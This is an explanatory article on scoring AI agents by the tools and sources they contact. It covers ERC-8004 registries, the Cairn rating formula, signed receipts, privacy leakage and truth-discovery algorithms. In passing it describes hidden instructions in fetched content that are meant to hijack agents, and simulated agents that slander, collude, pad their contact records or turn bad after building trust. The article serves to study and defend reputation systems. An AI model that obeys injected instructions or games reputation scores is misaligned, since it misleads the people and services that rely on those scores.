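# Scoring AI agents by the tools and sources they use

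## What it means to judge an agent by what it contacts

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. A resource is any tool, data source, website or service that an agent contacts to do its work. A contact is one recorded use of a resource by an agent. A contact graph is a network with agents on one side and resources on the other, with a link between an agent and each resource it has used. Judging an agent by its contacts means using this graph to estimate how well the agent works, without waiting for someone to check its output.

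Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard from the AI company Anthropic. According to Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, public marketplaces and the MCP registry together list millions of skills (reusable instructions for agents) and thousands of servers, which offer tens of thousands of tools. Agents have public registries too. Readers can learn from a listing that something exists and perhaps who runs it, but not how well it performs.

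Suppose an agent requests access to a materials-science database that has never dealt with it. Nobody has rated the agent, but its tool use is on record. Over the past month it queried a community materials service, downloaded preprint listings from an aggregator, called a unit-conversion tool on a volunteer-run MCP server and ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs. Chard and colleagues use much the same list to show how many separate judgements an agent has to make about its resources. The database's operator has the opposite problem. She must decide whether to let the agent in when she knows a fair amount about the four resources but nothing directly about the agent.

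### Reliability, reputation and trust

Reliability is how often an agent or resource actually does what it should, for a stated kind of task. The kind of task matters. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of one agent with a 92% success rate on 500 debugging jobs, and a newer one with 88% on 50 debugging jobs and 85% on 30 security audits. Ranking them by a single overall score would probably send a critical security audit to the first agent, even though its record is almost entirely in debugging.

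A reputation score is a published estimate of reliability, and it may be wrong. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang (2009) borrows a dictionary definition of reputation as what people generally say or believe about someone's character or standing, and a widespread belief can be inaccurate. Chard and colleagues found an example on Moltbook, a social platform for autonomous agents. They had an AI model grade three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The grades had essentially no correlation with karma, the platform's own score (r = 0.02). The AI grader may also be wrong, although a second model that regraded 3,306 of the comments mostly agreed with it (r = 0.85).

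Trust, in Jøsang's account, is a relationship in which one party depends on another that has the power to deliver or not. Two services can accept the same estimate of an agent's reliability and still decide differently about admitting it, because one would lose a pizza order if the agent failed and the other a medical diagnosis. Yu and Singh (2002) point out in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* that passwords, keys and certificates can establish who a party is without giving any reason to think it will act in your interest.

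Yu and Singh also distinguish a bad reputation from none. Their model splits belief about an agent into three parts that add up to one, which are belief that it is trustworthy, belief that it is not, and a remainder committed to neither. An agent with a good but short record might get 0.8, 0 and 0.2, while a complete newcomer gets 0, 0 and 1. An agent is trusted when the first number exceeds the second by at least some threshold. For a newcomer the difference is zero, so the decision depends entirely on the threshold. Cairn, the reputation service that Chard and colleagues built, similarly gives an unrated tool or agent a middling score of 0.5 with a confidence of zero. The database's operator should likewise treat the missing ratings as an absence of information, not as a mediocre record.

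### Outcomes, ratings and contacts

The best evidence about an agent is direct evidence, meaning checked outcomes of its own work. The strength of this evidence varies widely with the kind of check. Chishti and colleagues rank static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) below automated tests, and both below review by an expert actively looking for faults. Strong checks take a lot of work, and they help only if someone has already done them.

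Failing that, she could turn to ratings by others. In Yu and Singh's model, an agent that has never dealt with a stranger finds witnesses that have and combines their testimony. This testimony is reliable only if the witnesses really interacted with the stranger and report the interaction honestly.

Contacts are a third, more indirect kind of evidence. The log of the unit-conversion calls shows only that this agent used that tool. It contains no opinions about anyone and no assessment of the finished dataset. Any conclusion about the agent's reliability needs a further premise linking reliability to the use of that tool.

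### What a public agent registry offers: ERC-8004

Before relying on such a premise, the operator might look the agent up in the registries of ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the registries went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* lists the standard's authors as coming from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google.

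The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token, which points to a file where the owner describes the agent and lists the addresses for reaching it. The Reputation Registry holds client feedback, which consists of a numerical value, two optional free-text tags and a link to an optional file. That file can include the task, a proof of payment and the name of an MCP tool. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as re-running the job. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the system on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May 2026 and found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on any of them. The ratings therefore lack the checked outcomes that were supposed to support them when the stakes are high.

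The protocol deliberately leaves much unspecified. In an earlier revision hosted by Ethereum, the more complex scoring is expected to happen off the blockchain, in reputation services that other people will build. That revision acknowledges that Sybil identities (many identities controlled by one party and presented as independent) can inflate an agent's reputation, and that the protocol cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. It also limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The deployed version has neither restriction, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can post feedback on any scale, even without having used the agent.

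Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents, and only 34,461 of them, about a fifth, had any feedback. Many of the rest are empty placeholders, so the share among working agents could well be higher. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The researchers then flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from a common source, which is circumstantial evidence of common control. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, only about 6,000 agents still have a rating. On Base, one extra rating is enough to push a typical rated agent's average to 90 out of 100, and it costs about a quarter of a cent.

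A more basic problem for the operator is that ERC-8004 does not record an agent's contacts, so a contact graph has to come from other data. A registration file lists addresses for services the agent offers to others, and a feedback file names the MCP tool that the client used and is commenting on. Neither registry has a standard place for the tools the agent called, and Xiong and colleagues note that agents do their work off the blockchain, largely out of view. A separate proposal hosted by Ethereum, ERC-8257, covers tools but would not supply the graph either. It would let an agent compare declared prices and verify that nobody has altered a tool's published description, but that would not show whether the tool is any good.

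### The reciprocal assumption

Suppose the operator has such a graph. It is useful if we assume that reliable agents tend to use reliable resources, and that resources used by reliable agents tend to be reliable. The operator can then make inferences in both directions. If she sees that an agent uses well-maintained services, she raises her estimate of the agent. If she sees that several agents with good records use an obscure conversion tool, she raises her estimate of the tool.

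The two are easy to run together, and they can differ enormously in strength. Take an invented log of 1,000 contacts in which most resources are sound and most of the traffic comes from bad agents:

| | With reliable resources | With unreliable resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts by reliable agents | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Contacts by unreliable agents | 810 | 90 | 900 |

Reliable agents behave as the assumption requires. Only 1% of their contacts involve an unreliable resource, compared with about 9% across the whole log, so knowing that an agent is reliable helps predict the reliability of the resources it uses. But contact with a reliable resource is very weak evidence that the agent is reliable, because unreliable agents also mostly use reliable resources. A contact picked at random has a 10% chance of coming from a reliable agent, and learning that the resource was reliable raises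 that chance only to 10.9%. Contact with an unreliable resource is much stronger evidence, since it lowers the chance from 10% to about 1%.

The imbalance can also go the other way. Agents that investigate online fraud may spend most of their working time on fraudulent sites, so a visit from one of them is no evidence that a site is reliable, however good the agent is. But if those agents also use a restricted archive that admits almost no one else, contact with the archive is strong evidence about the agent. Within a single log, the two inferences are always linked to some degree, because if reliable agents and reliable resources meet more often than chance would predict, each is some evidence for the other. In practice, one inference may still be too weak to use, so evidence that one works doesn't justify relying on the other.

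"Reciprocal" could mislead here because it also describes ordinary online marketplaces. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the basic idea of a reputation system as letting parties rate each other, for example after a transaction. Under the reciprocal assumption, nobody rates anybody. The unit-conversion tool does not evaluate the agent, and the agent may have called it only because it was first on a list. The observer is the one who draws inferences in both directions, from the tool to the agent and from the agent to the tool. The typical error also changes from a dishonest rating to an accurate contact record that means nothing.

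The idea is older than AI agents. Web search engines ranked a page partly by the pages that linked to it, and the computer security system Polonium judged whether a file was malicious partly from the machines on which it appeared. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) treats the quality of resources and the reliability of other parties as one problem, deciding what to depend on online before using it. *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a position paper from ENISA, the European Union's information-security agency, is largely about threats to such systems. None of this older work establishes that an AI agent can be judged by what it contacts. A link from one web page to another is usually some sort of recommendation, but an agent's log may include a tool that it called once, got nonsense from and never used again.

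### Why contacts might be informative

Contacts are useful mainly because they can be available when better evidence is not. Scoring an agent or resource with little or no history, known as the cold start problem, is still unsolved for agents. Chishti and colleagues list some possible remedies, such as demanding a larger deposit from newcomers, confining them to sandboxed tasks or setting them demonstration tasks, and add that finding the right balance will require empirical study. An agent that nobody has rated may already have made thousands of tool calls, which can be used to score it. But an agent that has only just started running has no contacts to judge it by.

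Contacts also accumulate without anyone having to give an opinion. Chard and colleagues argue that early reputation systems for web services never got past the prototype stage because they had too few raters. Their remedy is to have a small AI model rate tool calls automatically, but this still requires a judgement of each call, which a contact log does not. The number of contacts in a log can mislead, however, because ten thousand calls to one converter reflect at most one decision to use it.

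None of this explains why contacts should predict reliability. There are three plausible reasons, and they have quite different consequences.

One reason is that the resource affects the agent's output. Chard and colleagues describe how fetched content can be wrong, out of date or contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, and how a data service can change its format and fail silently. If the converter mixes up its units, the dataset will be wrong however capable the agent is. This seems the most solid of the three reasons, but it applies only to contacts whose results the agent used. Also, although a bad resource can ruin good work, a good one can't supply judgement the agent lacks.

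Another explanation is that good agents choose good tools and sources. An agent that can tell a maintained database from an abandoned one may be competent in other ways too. Its choice of database is then evidence of competence but doesn't cause it. This explanation only applies when the agent had a choice, and many agents use a tool list that somebody else has fixed.

In that case the contacts may still be informative, because the same operator shaped the agent and chose its resources. A careful operator is likely both to test the agent properly and to connect it to decent tools. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 distinct texts among the descriptions of 98,702 agents, and the 50 most common texts covered 77.3% of the agents, which suggests that common origins are widespread. Agents from one template probably also share a tool list, though the study did not examine tool calls. If they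 do, a score based on contacts largely rates whoever wrote the template.

Which reason applies makes a practical difference to the database's operator. Suppose she admits the agent on condition that it switches to a better converter. If the old converter was corrupting its results, the agent improves. If the converter was only a sign of poor judgement or a careless operator, the agent's record looks better, but the agent remains about as unreliable as before on everything else. An agent can also change while its contacts stay the same. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's registered signature doesn't include its language model, even though agents behave very differently depending on the model. The agent's operator could replace the model without changing the tool list, and any score computed from contacts alone would stay the same.

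## Recording which agent used which tool or source

A contact graph starts as a list of events. Major agent frameworks provide hooks that let outside code watch each tool call as it happens. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a recorder that uses these hooks to save the tool's name, the arguments and the reported result of every call in a user's session. To turn this list into a graph, the database's operator has to decide which agent each event belongs to, which resource it involved and how much it should count.

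A hook that logs tool calls does not record what happens inside a tool. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) has nine basic tools, one of which runs arbitrary code and could in theory do the work of the other eight. If that agent downloads a dataset with a script, the log shows the call to the code runner but not the site the data came from.

### What counts as one agent

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that can carry an identity: the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions, persona and tools), the workload (one running copy), and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. If each node in the graph is a model, every agent built on a popular model shares one record. If each node is a running copy, the record may end within minutes. The configured agent, together with its operator, is usually the best unit, because the instructions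 and tools belong to it. The record can then combine contacts from all its copies, though a thousand copies making the same call still reflect one configuration.

Logs often don't show which agent used a tool or source. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (the secret strings that software uses to log in to a service). A service may therefore record a whole department's activity under one key. An agent's identity also has to last, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that an operator on an open network may be able to abandon one identity easily and create another.

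The harder case is an agent whose operator replaces only the model. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) treats the model and the software and machine that run it as replaceable, while the agent's declared identity, memory and procedures carry over. That is a sensible reason to keep the same node for the agent, but it doesn't show that the old record still predicts anything.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open-weight models. They gave each model the same persona, memories and rules, and asked how it would handle pressure to break a policy. They then put it through multiple-choice scenarios from 12 regulated fields, with a round of pushback. Over 5,760 runs, an AI judge rated every model's stated commitment at 4 or 5 out of 5. With the shared persona and memories loaded, Gemma complied in 97.1% of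 runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Swapping Gemma with either of the others changed the rate by more than re-running the same model did, while swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference.

These effects are small. The confidence interval for Gemma and DeepSeek runs from 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They measured whether agents complied with policies rather than which tools they chose. Still, the result suggests that asking an agent whether it has changed is useless, and that the size of the change depends on the pair of models.

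*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a version change cancels all earlier evidence until someone re-tests the agent. That seems wasteful if some version changes have little effect. The operator could instead record the model version with each contact, set older contacts aside after a version change, and restore them if the agent does as well as before on the same tests.

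### What counts as one resource

Cairn recognises three kinds of entity: data sources, capabilities (MCP servers, tools and services) and other agents. Chard and colleagues want all ratings of an entity to be collected in one place, even when its address varies. For example, one log entry for a web address that returns the comments on a post may contain a particular post's identifier and a request to sort by newest, while another has a placeholder and no sort order. Cairn merges the two because neither detail affects how the service behaves. In PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, it keeps individual records separate because each identifier refers to a different paper.

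Both examples have a record identifier in the address, so no rule based on address format can tell them apart. Someone has to decide, site by site, whether to score the service or the item it returns. Other merges are safe to automate. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied the pages that AI search engines cite. They put host names in lower case and removed "www.", tracking parameters, trailing slashes and fragments that point to a place within a page.

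For MCP, an operator can record either the server or the individual tool. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) catalogued 177,436 public MCP tools, and each server packages one or more of them. If a server has a good search function and a broken converter, a single score for the server can obscure the fault, but a score for each tool may rest on only a few contacts. Websites have the same problem. In Chen and Koudas's data on US home internet, 13% of Gemini's citations went to Reddit, and a single Reddit node would combine posts of very different quality. It makes sense to log the finest unit available, since the operator can group detailed records later but can't split a total.

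### Which contacts reflect a choice

The log also has to record who chose each resource. Often the developer of the agent software chose it. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) ran different agent programs on business websites. Even on sites that were easy for agents to read, openclaw averaged 6.9 web searches per run, while claude-code averaged 0.1. The average number of searches also depended on the site, rising from 1.8 to 4.5 across 1,056 businesses as sites became harder to read.

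Search tools also select sources for the agent. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. Sometimes the user chooses the source by pasting in a link.

Each entry should include the tools that were available and whether the user or developer required the call. Required calls belong in the graph because they still affect the output, but they shouldn't count as evidence of the agent's judgement.

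Even a free choice is uninformative if every agent makes it. If all 200 agents in a graph use the same sandbox, learning that an agent uses it doesn't change the odds that the agent is reliable. Search engines reduce the weight of common words by multiplying by something like log₂(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If we count agents instead of documents, a tool that all 200 use gets a weight of 0, and one that 25 use gets a weight of 3. But a tool with only one user gets the highest weight, about 7.6, even though there is no other agent to compare that user with.

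### Reading a source and relying on it

Agents cite only a minority of the web addresses their searches return. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the share cited ranged from 1.7% to 34.0% across platforms in traces of real use. The rest may include pages that the agent opened and sensibly rejected, and recording those as ordinary contacts in a graph would penalise the agent for good judgement.

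Citations are a better guide, but *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) warns that even a displayed citation may not have materially supported the answer. An agent can also rely on a source without contacting it. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands had no supporting page. The log should therefore record whether each source was returned by a search, opened, or cited in the output. Cairn makes a similar distinction for ratings, with a suggested weight of 1.0 for using a resource directly and 0.5 for inspecting it without using it.

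### How much each link should weigh

The simplest weight is 1 if the agent ever used the resource and 0 if it didn't. This treats a single failed call the same as daily use. The obvious alternative is the raw number of calls, which has a worse problem. Here is an invented month for the materials-science agent, which called the converter once for every row of a table:

| Resource | Calls | Share of weight, present or absent | Share of weight, raw count | Share of weight, log₂(1 + calls) |
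|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit converter | 1,023 | 25% | 96.1% | 50% |
| Materials service | 31 | 25% | 2.9% | 25% |
| Preprint aggregator | 7 | 25% | 0.7% | 15% |
| Code sandbox | 3 | 25% | 0.3% | 10% |

Suppose the converter has a reliability of 0.6 and the other three resources have 0.9. A plain weighted average of the resources gives the agent a score of 0.83 with present-or-absent links, 0.75 with logarithms and 0.61 with raw counts, which is close to the converter's own 0.6. If the agent had converted the whole table in one call, the raw-count average would have been 0.89 for the same work. The logarithm, which Chen and Koudas use for citation counts, is a compromise that keeps some information about frequency.

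Dividing each count by the agent's total calls doesn't help with this, since the converter still gets 96.1%. It does help when the operator scores the converter based on the agents that use it. If ten quieter agents each call the converter ten times, the busy agent still accounts for 91% of the raw calls. After the division, no agent can contribute more than 1.

The right weight for a link depends on why contact with a tool or source is supposed to matter. If contacts matter because they reveal the agent's choices, recording each link only as present or absent is about right. If they matter because bad resources corrupt the output, the number of results the agent used is the better measure, since it reflects exposure.

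Weighting by outcome, for example by counting only successful calls, is attractive but depends on who decides what success is. Mittal uses "confident-wrong" for a fluent, well-formed, incorrect answer that arrives without an error message. A log that records only whether the call returned something will count such an answer as a success. Outcomes could also be counted twice if they feed into the resource's own score.

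Old contacts should probably count for less than recent ones. A common rule multiplies a contact's weight by 2^(−t/h), where t is its age and h is the half-life. Cairn's ratings have a half-life of three days. At that rate, a month-old contact would keep about a thousandth of its weight, which would wipe out most of the history of an agent that runs monthly. Chen and Koudas provide some evidence on how quickly sources change. They asked the same questions daily for 90 days and compared citation patterns within websites across two-week windows. About two-thirds of the variation was repeatable within a window, but windows ten weeks apart shared only 14% of it for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. For web sources, a half-life of a few weeks therefore looks more reasonable than one of days or years, though a fixed tool list may stay accurate for much longer.

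### Declared tools and the market for lemons

Scoring an agent by the tools it uses requires a log of that use. The list of tools an agent declares is easier to read, but it may be inaccurate. Otsuka and colleagues note that agent cards, the public files in which agents describe themselves under the Agent2Agent protocol, are self-declared. A signature on a card can show who published it, but not whether its contents are true. A list of permitted tools also doesn't show which tools the agent used, because an agent that logs in to an MCP server gets access to every tool there, including any it never calls.

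Mittal gives a formal argument for distrusting such declarations, drawing on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"). In Mittal's model, providers are either reliable or unreliable, and callers see only what the providers advertise. Advertising is free and nobody checks it. If one advertisement made callers expect better work than another, every provider would switch to it, so the difference could not last. In equilibrium, callers must treat all providers as average. No provider will therefore pay to become reliable, because callers would not notice.

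A second theorem gives the conditions under which a credential can fix this. Let g be what a provider gains when callers think it is reliable rather than unreliable. The credential costs a reliable provider c_H and an unreliable one c_H + c. It separates the two types exactly when c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g, so that it is worth getting for reliable providers and too expensive for unreliable ones. If g is 0.37 and the credential costs a reliable provider 0.10, it must cost an unreliable one more than 0.37.

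The proofs are sound for the model, but the first result follows fairly directly from the assumption that callers can judge providers only by their advertisements. Real callers remember bad service and can run tests. Mittal's simulation doesn't add evidence about real markets, because it queries no language model. It assigns providers a reliability of 0.55 or 0.92 and assumes that correct answers can be recognised. Average reliability fell to 0.55 when nobody checked the advertisements and stayed near 0.92 when c was 1.5 times g. Mittal says the simulation only illustrates the proofs.

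Calling a reputable public tool is about as easy for an unreliable agent as for a reliable one, so c is close to zero. The second theorem then implies that once agents know such calls raise their scores, the calls recorded in a contact graph can't separate good agents from bad ones, and padding the graph with them becomes worthwhile. Contact with a restricted archive remains more informative, provided that unreliable agents find it harder to get in.

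### Logs, signed receipts and attested execution

An observed tool call is better evidence than a declared one, but it matters who observed it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that an agent's own log is weak evidence because the code that misbehaves also writes the log, and the operator can edit it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime, which is the program that executes the model's tool calls, signs a receipt for each call. These receipts expose calls that the model invents or omits. They don't help if the operator is dishonest, since the operator usually controls the runtime. The recorder in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* also gives users signed checkpoints, which let users detect later changes to the records covered.

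In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that the agent calls signs the receipt. The service records the type of action, the time, whether the call succeeded, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output. It encrypts this record so that only the agent's owner can read it, then posts it to a public log that nobody can alter without detection. In most of the rival schemes Figuera surveys, the agent, its platform or a gateway on the operator's side signs the receipt instead.

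Sello is designed for owners who want to check on their own agents, and it is less useful to a stranger who wants to score those agents. The database's operator can read only the receipts that the owner decrypts for her, and the owner has an incentive to leave out the embarrassing ones. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, and that a service could collude with an agent's operator to fabricate them. Disreputable services presumably have the least reason to take part, which is a serious gap because contacts with them are often the most informative.

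Attested execution also provides signed evidence about the software that is running. Otsuka and colleagues describe one system that checks properties such as the fingerprint of a program's container image before giving the program a credential. They point out that this authenticates the container but doesn't show what the agent will do next. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an early draft of a standard for agent networks, nevertheless makes attestation a component of an agent's trust score. This confuses the quality of the record with the quality of the agent, since an attested agent can still be terrible. It would be cleaner to let attestation raise confidence in the links without changing the agent's score, much as Hood's draft already keeps the strength of identity checks separate from the score.

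### The privacy cost of pooling logs

A contact graph is most useful when many organisations contribute to it, but their logs reveal what their users are working on. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an eavesdropper could learn from which sites research agents visit and when, without seeing any page or prompt. The agents visited 70 to 140 domains per query. By the researchers' own similarity measure, the attack recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. Over several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as gender or political ideology. The tests included synthetic users, so the figures for real people may differ. But a pooled log would contain the same kind of data, and often the tool arguments too.

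The defences in that study reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29%. One of them generates decoy prompts so that the agent visits irrelevant sites, which would fill a contact graph with irrelevant contacts. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) recommends access controls, collecting less data and limiting how long anyone keeps it. For scoring, contributors could share only a weight for each pair of agent and resource, without arguments, order or exact times. That would remove the timing data the attack uses, but a list of the clinics and support forums an agent has visited would still be revealing.

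## Scoring the tools and sources

To score the materials-science agent by the four tools and sources it used, the database's operator first needs a score for each of them. For a tool such as the unit converter, she can collect ratings from agents that have called it. Ratings work less well for sources of information, because a reader often can't tell whether a page is right. Researchers have instead compared the claims of many sources with one another. Both methods describe a resource as it was when someone last used it, and many resources change.

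### How Cairn turns ratings into a score

A rating in Cairn has a score s, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and a weight w. For each resource, Cairn keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. A new rating adds w × s to α and w × (1 − s) to β, so α grows with good experiences and β with bad ones. α and β define a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. Chard and colleagues took this scheme from a 2002 design by Jøsang and Ismail, and made old ratings fade with elapsed time. The amount by which each number exceeds 1 halves every three days, so after t days α becomes 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−t/3), and β changes in the same way.

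When someone asks for a score, Cairn applies this decay and then computes:

- the estimated success rate, μ = α / (α + β)
- the amount of evidence left, n = (α − 1) + (β − 1)
- the confidence, c = n / (n + 3)
- the score, c × μ + (1 − c) × 0.5

Here are the results for a few simple histories, with every rating at full weight:

| History | α | β | μ | n | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
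| One rating of 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| Ten fresh ratings of 1 | 11 | 1 | 0.917 | 10 | 0.769 | 0.821 |
| The same ten, three days later | 6 | 1 | 0.857 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.723 |

A single rating, hostile or friendly, has little effect on a new tool's score. But this caution also means that the score partly measures how many ratings a tool attracts. The formula pulls every score towards 0.5 twice, once through the starting values of α and β and once through c. A flawless converter that gets one rating a day never scores above about 0.72. With one rating a week, its score peaks at 0.56 and its confidence at 0.29, just under the 0.3 that Cairn requires by default before recommending anything. A converter that works only 80% of the time but gets 20 ratings a day scores about 0.78. The operator would do better to look at μ and n separately than to rank tools by the final score.

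Few tools have that many ratings so far. When Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search function, its live database held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, an average of about four each. Four fresh, perfect ratings give a score of 0.69.

The ratings also depend on what the rater can see. Cairn's AI rater reads the tool call and an excerpt of the result. It sensibly gives a 0 to any content containing instructions to the agent. But a wrong answer stated confidently by the unit converter will probably get a good rating, because nothing in the excerpt shows that the number is wrong.

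### Testing the rule against dishonest raters

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule in a simulation in which agents repeatedly picked another agent, asked it for something, saw whether it succeeded and rated it. They simulated six kinds of agent:

| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
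| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Correct only for its own clique | 1 inside the clique, 0 outside |
| Camouflage | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

The experiments each used 100 random seeds and c = n/(n + 5), which is slightly more cautious than the default. The final scores of faulty agents differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average. This is impressive, but it must have taken many ratings. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the score can't get within 0.017 of its true accuracy until n reaches about 160. Agents with an accuracy near 0.5 need far fewer ratings, since the formula pulls scores towards 0.5. A tool with four ratings will have a much less accurate score.

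Slander had almost no effect while slanderers were a clear minority, but as they approached half of the population, the share of honest agents wrongly marked as bad rose to nearly all of them. Similarly, when requests were assigned at random, the scores exposed colluding cliques as long as they were in the minority, and detection collapsed beyond that. The limit is about half because if a fraction f of a flawless agent's ratings are slanderous zeros, its average rating is 1 − f, which drops below 0.5 once f exceeds a half. The result depends on the majority of ratings, and Cairn's formula limits the effect of each rating but not how many one rater can submit.

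Camouflage was less of a problem. Before the simulation ended, the scores exposed 95% of the agents that turned bad, and longer runs exposed the rest. The three-day half-life helps. If a perfect tool suddenly becomes useless and ratings keep arriving at a steady rate, its score falls to 0.5 after three days, however busy it is, because the new ratings carry as much weight as the old ones. A shorter half-life would expose it sooner but would leave rarely used tools with practically no score. Fading also helps a bad agent later, because once other agents stop calling it, its bad ratings fade and its score drifts back towards 0.5. In the simulation, agents then called it again and had to catch it again.

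These results are all for agents that rate other agents, and they may not apply to tools. Tools don't rate anyone, although a tool's developer could open accounts that do. More importantly, honest raters in the simulation always knew whether an answer was correct. Agents that call a unit converter often don't know this, so their ratings can be wrong even when they are honest.

### Scoring sources by comparing their claims

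If we knew which claims were true, we could easily work out which sources were accurate, and knowing which sources were accurate would help us identify the true claims. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate both together. In the basic version from Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, each question has one true answer and m possible wrong ones, and the algorithm works as follows:

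1. Give every source the same starting accuracy A, such as 0.8.
2. For each possible answer to a question, multiply together mA/(1 − A) for all the sources that support it. An answer with no support gets 1.
3. Divide each result by the total for that question, which gives the probability that the answer is true.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the accuracies stop changing.

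Their example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source 1 is right about everyone.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

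With only the first three sources and m = 5, there are three different answers for Carey, so each has a probability of 0.32 in the first round. But at least one other source agrees with source 1 on everyone else, so source 1's accuracy rises to 0.83, while source 2's falls to 0.65 and source 3's to 0.47. The probability of source 1's answer for Carey, which is correct, then rises to 0.59 in the second round and 0.70 in the third, so the algorithm breaks the tie without any outside information.

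Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 also introduced an error of its own. Adding them gives BEA three votes for Carey and a probability of 0.99 after one round. Source 1's estimated accuracy drops to 0.42, even though all its answers are right, and source 3's rises to 0.98, even though only two of its five answers are right. Further rounds reinforce the mistake because the copied answers now have more weight.

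The remedy is to look for shared errors. Accurate sources often agree because there is only one right answer, but two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two sources each have an accuracy of 0.8. If they are independent, they give the same correct answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.8% of the time. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, these figures become 77% and 16%. A shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared error multiplies them by about 20. The full algorithm estimates the probability of copying for each pair of sources and reduces a suspected copier's vote accordingly. It has to do this from the first round, because otherwise it can accept a widely copied error as true, and the error then no longer counts as evidence of copying.

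Dong and colleagues tested ways of weighing sources on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, where the task was to find each book's authors. They checked the results for 100 random books against the covers. A simple majority vote was right for 71% of them. Weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both gave 87%. A majority vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right just 58% of the time, so wide reuse of a source isn't a reliable sign of quality.

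*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copy detection fails when sources copy from a good source, because there are few shared errors to detect. It is also hard to work out which sources depend on which when several copy from one original that isn't in the data, or copy through intermediaries.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery to the web. The Google researchers used 2.8 billion statements that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the researchers had to separate extraction errors from errors on the pages.

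In the paper's example, five programs extract data from eight web pages. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Because the weaker programs misread several pages, the extracted data contain 12 votes for each country. The method first estimates what is actually on each page, giving more weight to programs that tend to agree with the others, and then estimates which claim is true. This gives the USA a probability of 0.995. Separating extraction errors from source errors also matters for agents, because an agent can misquote an accurate page, and a score based only on the agent's errors would lower the page's score.

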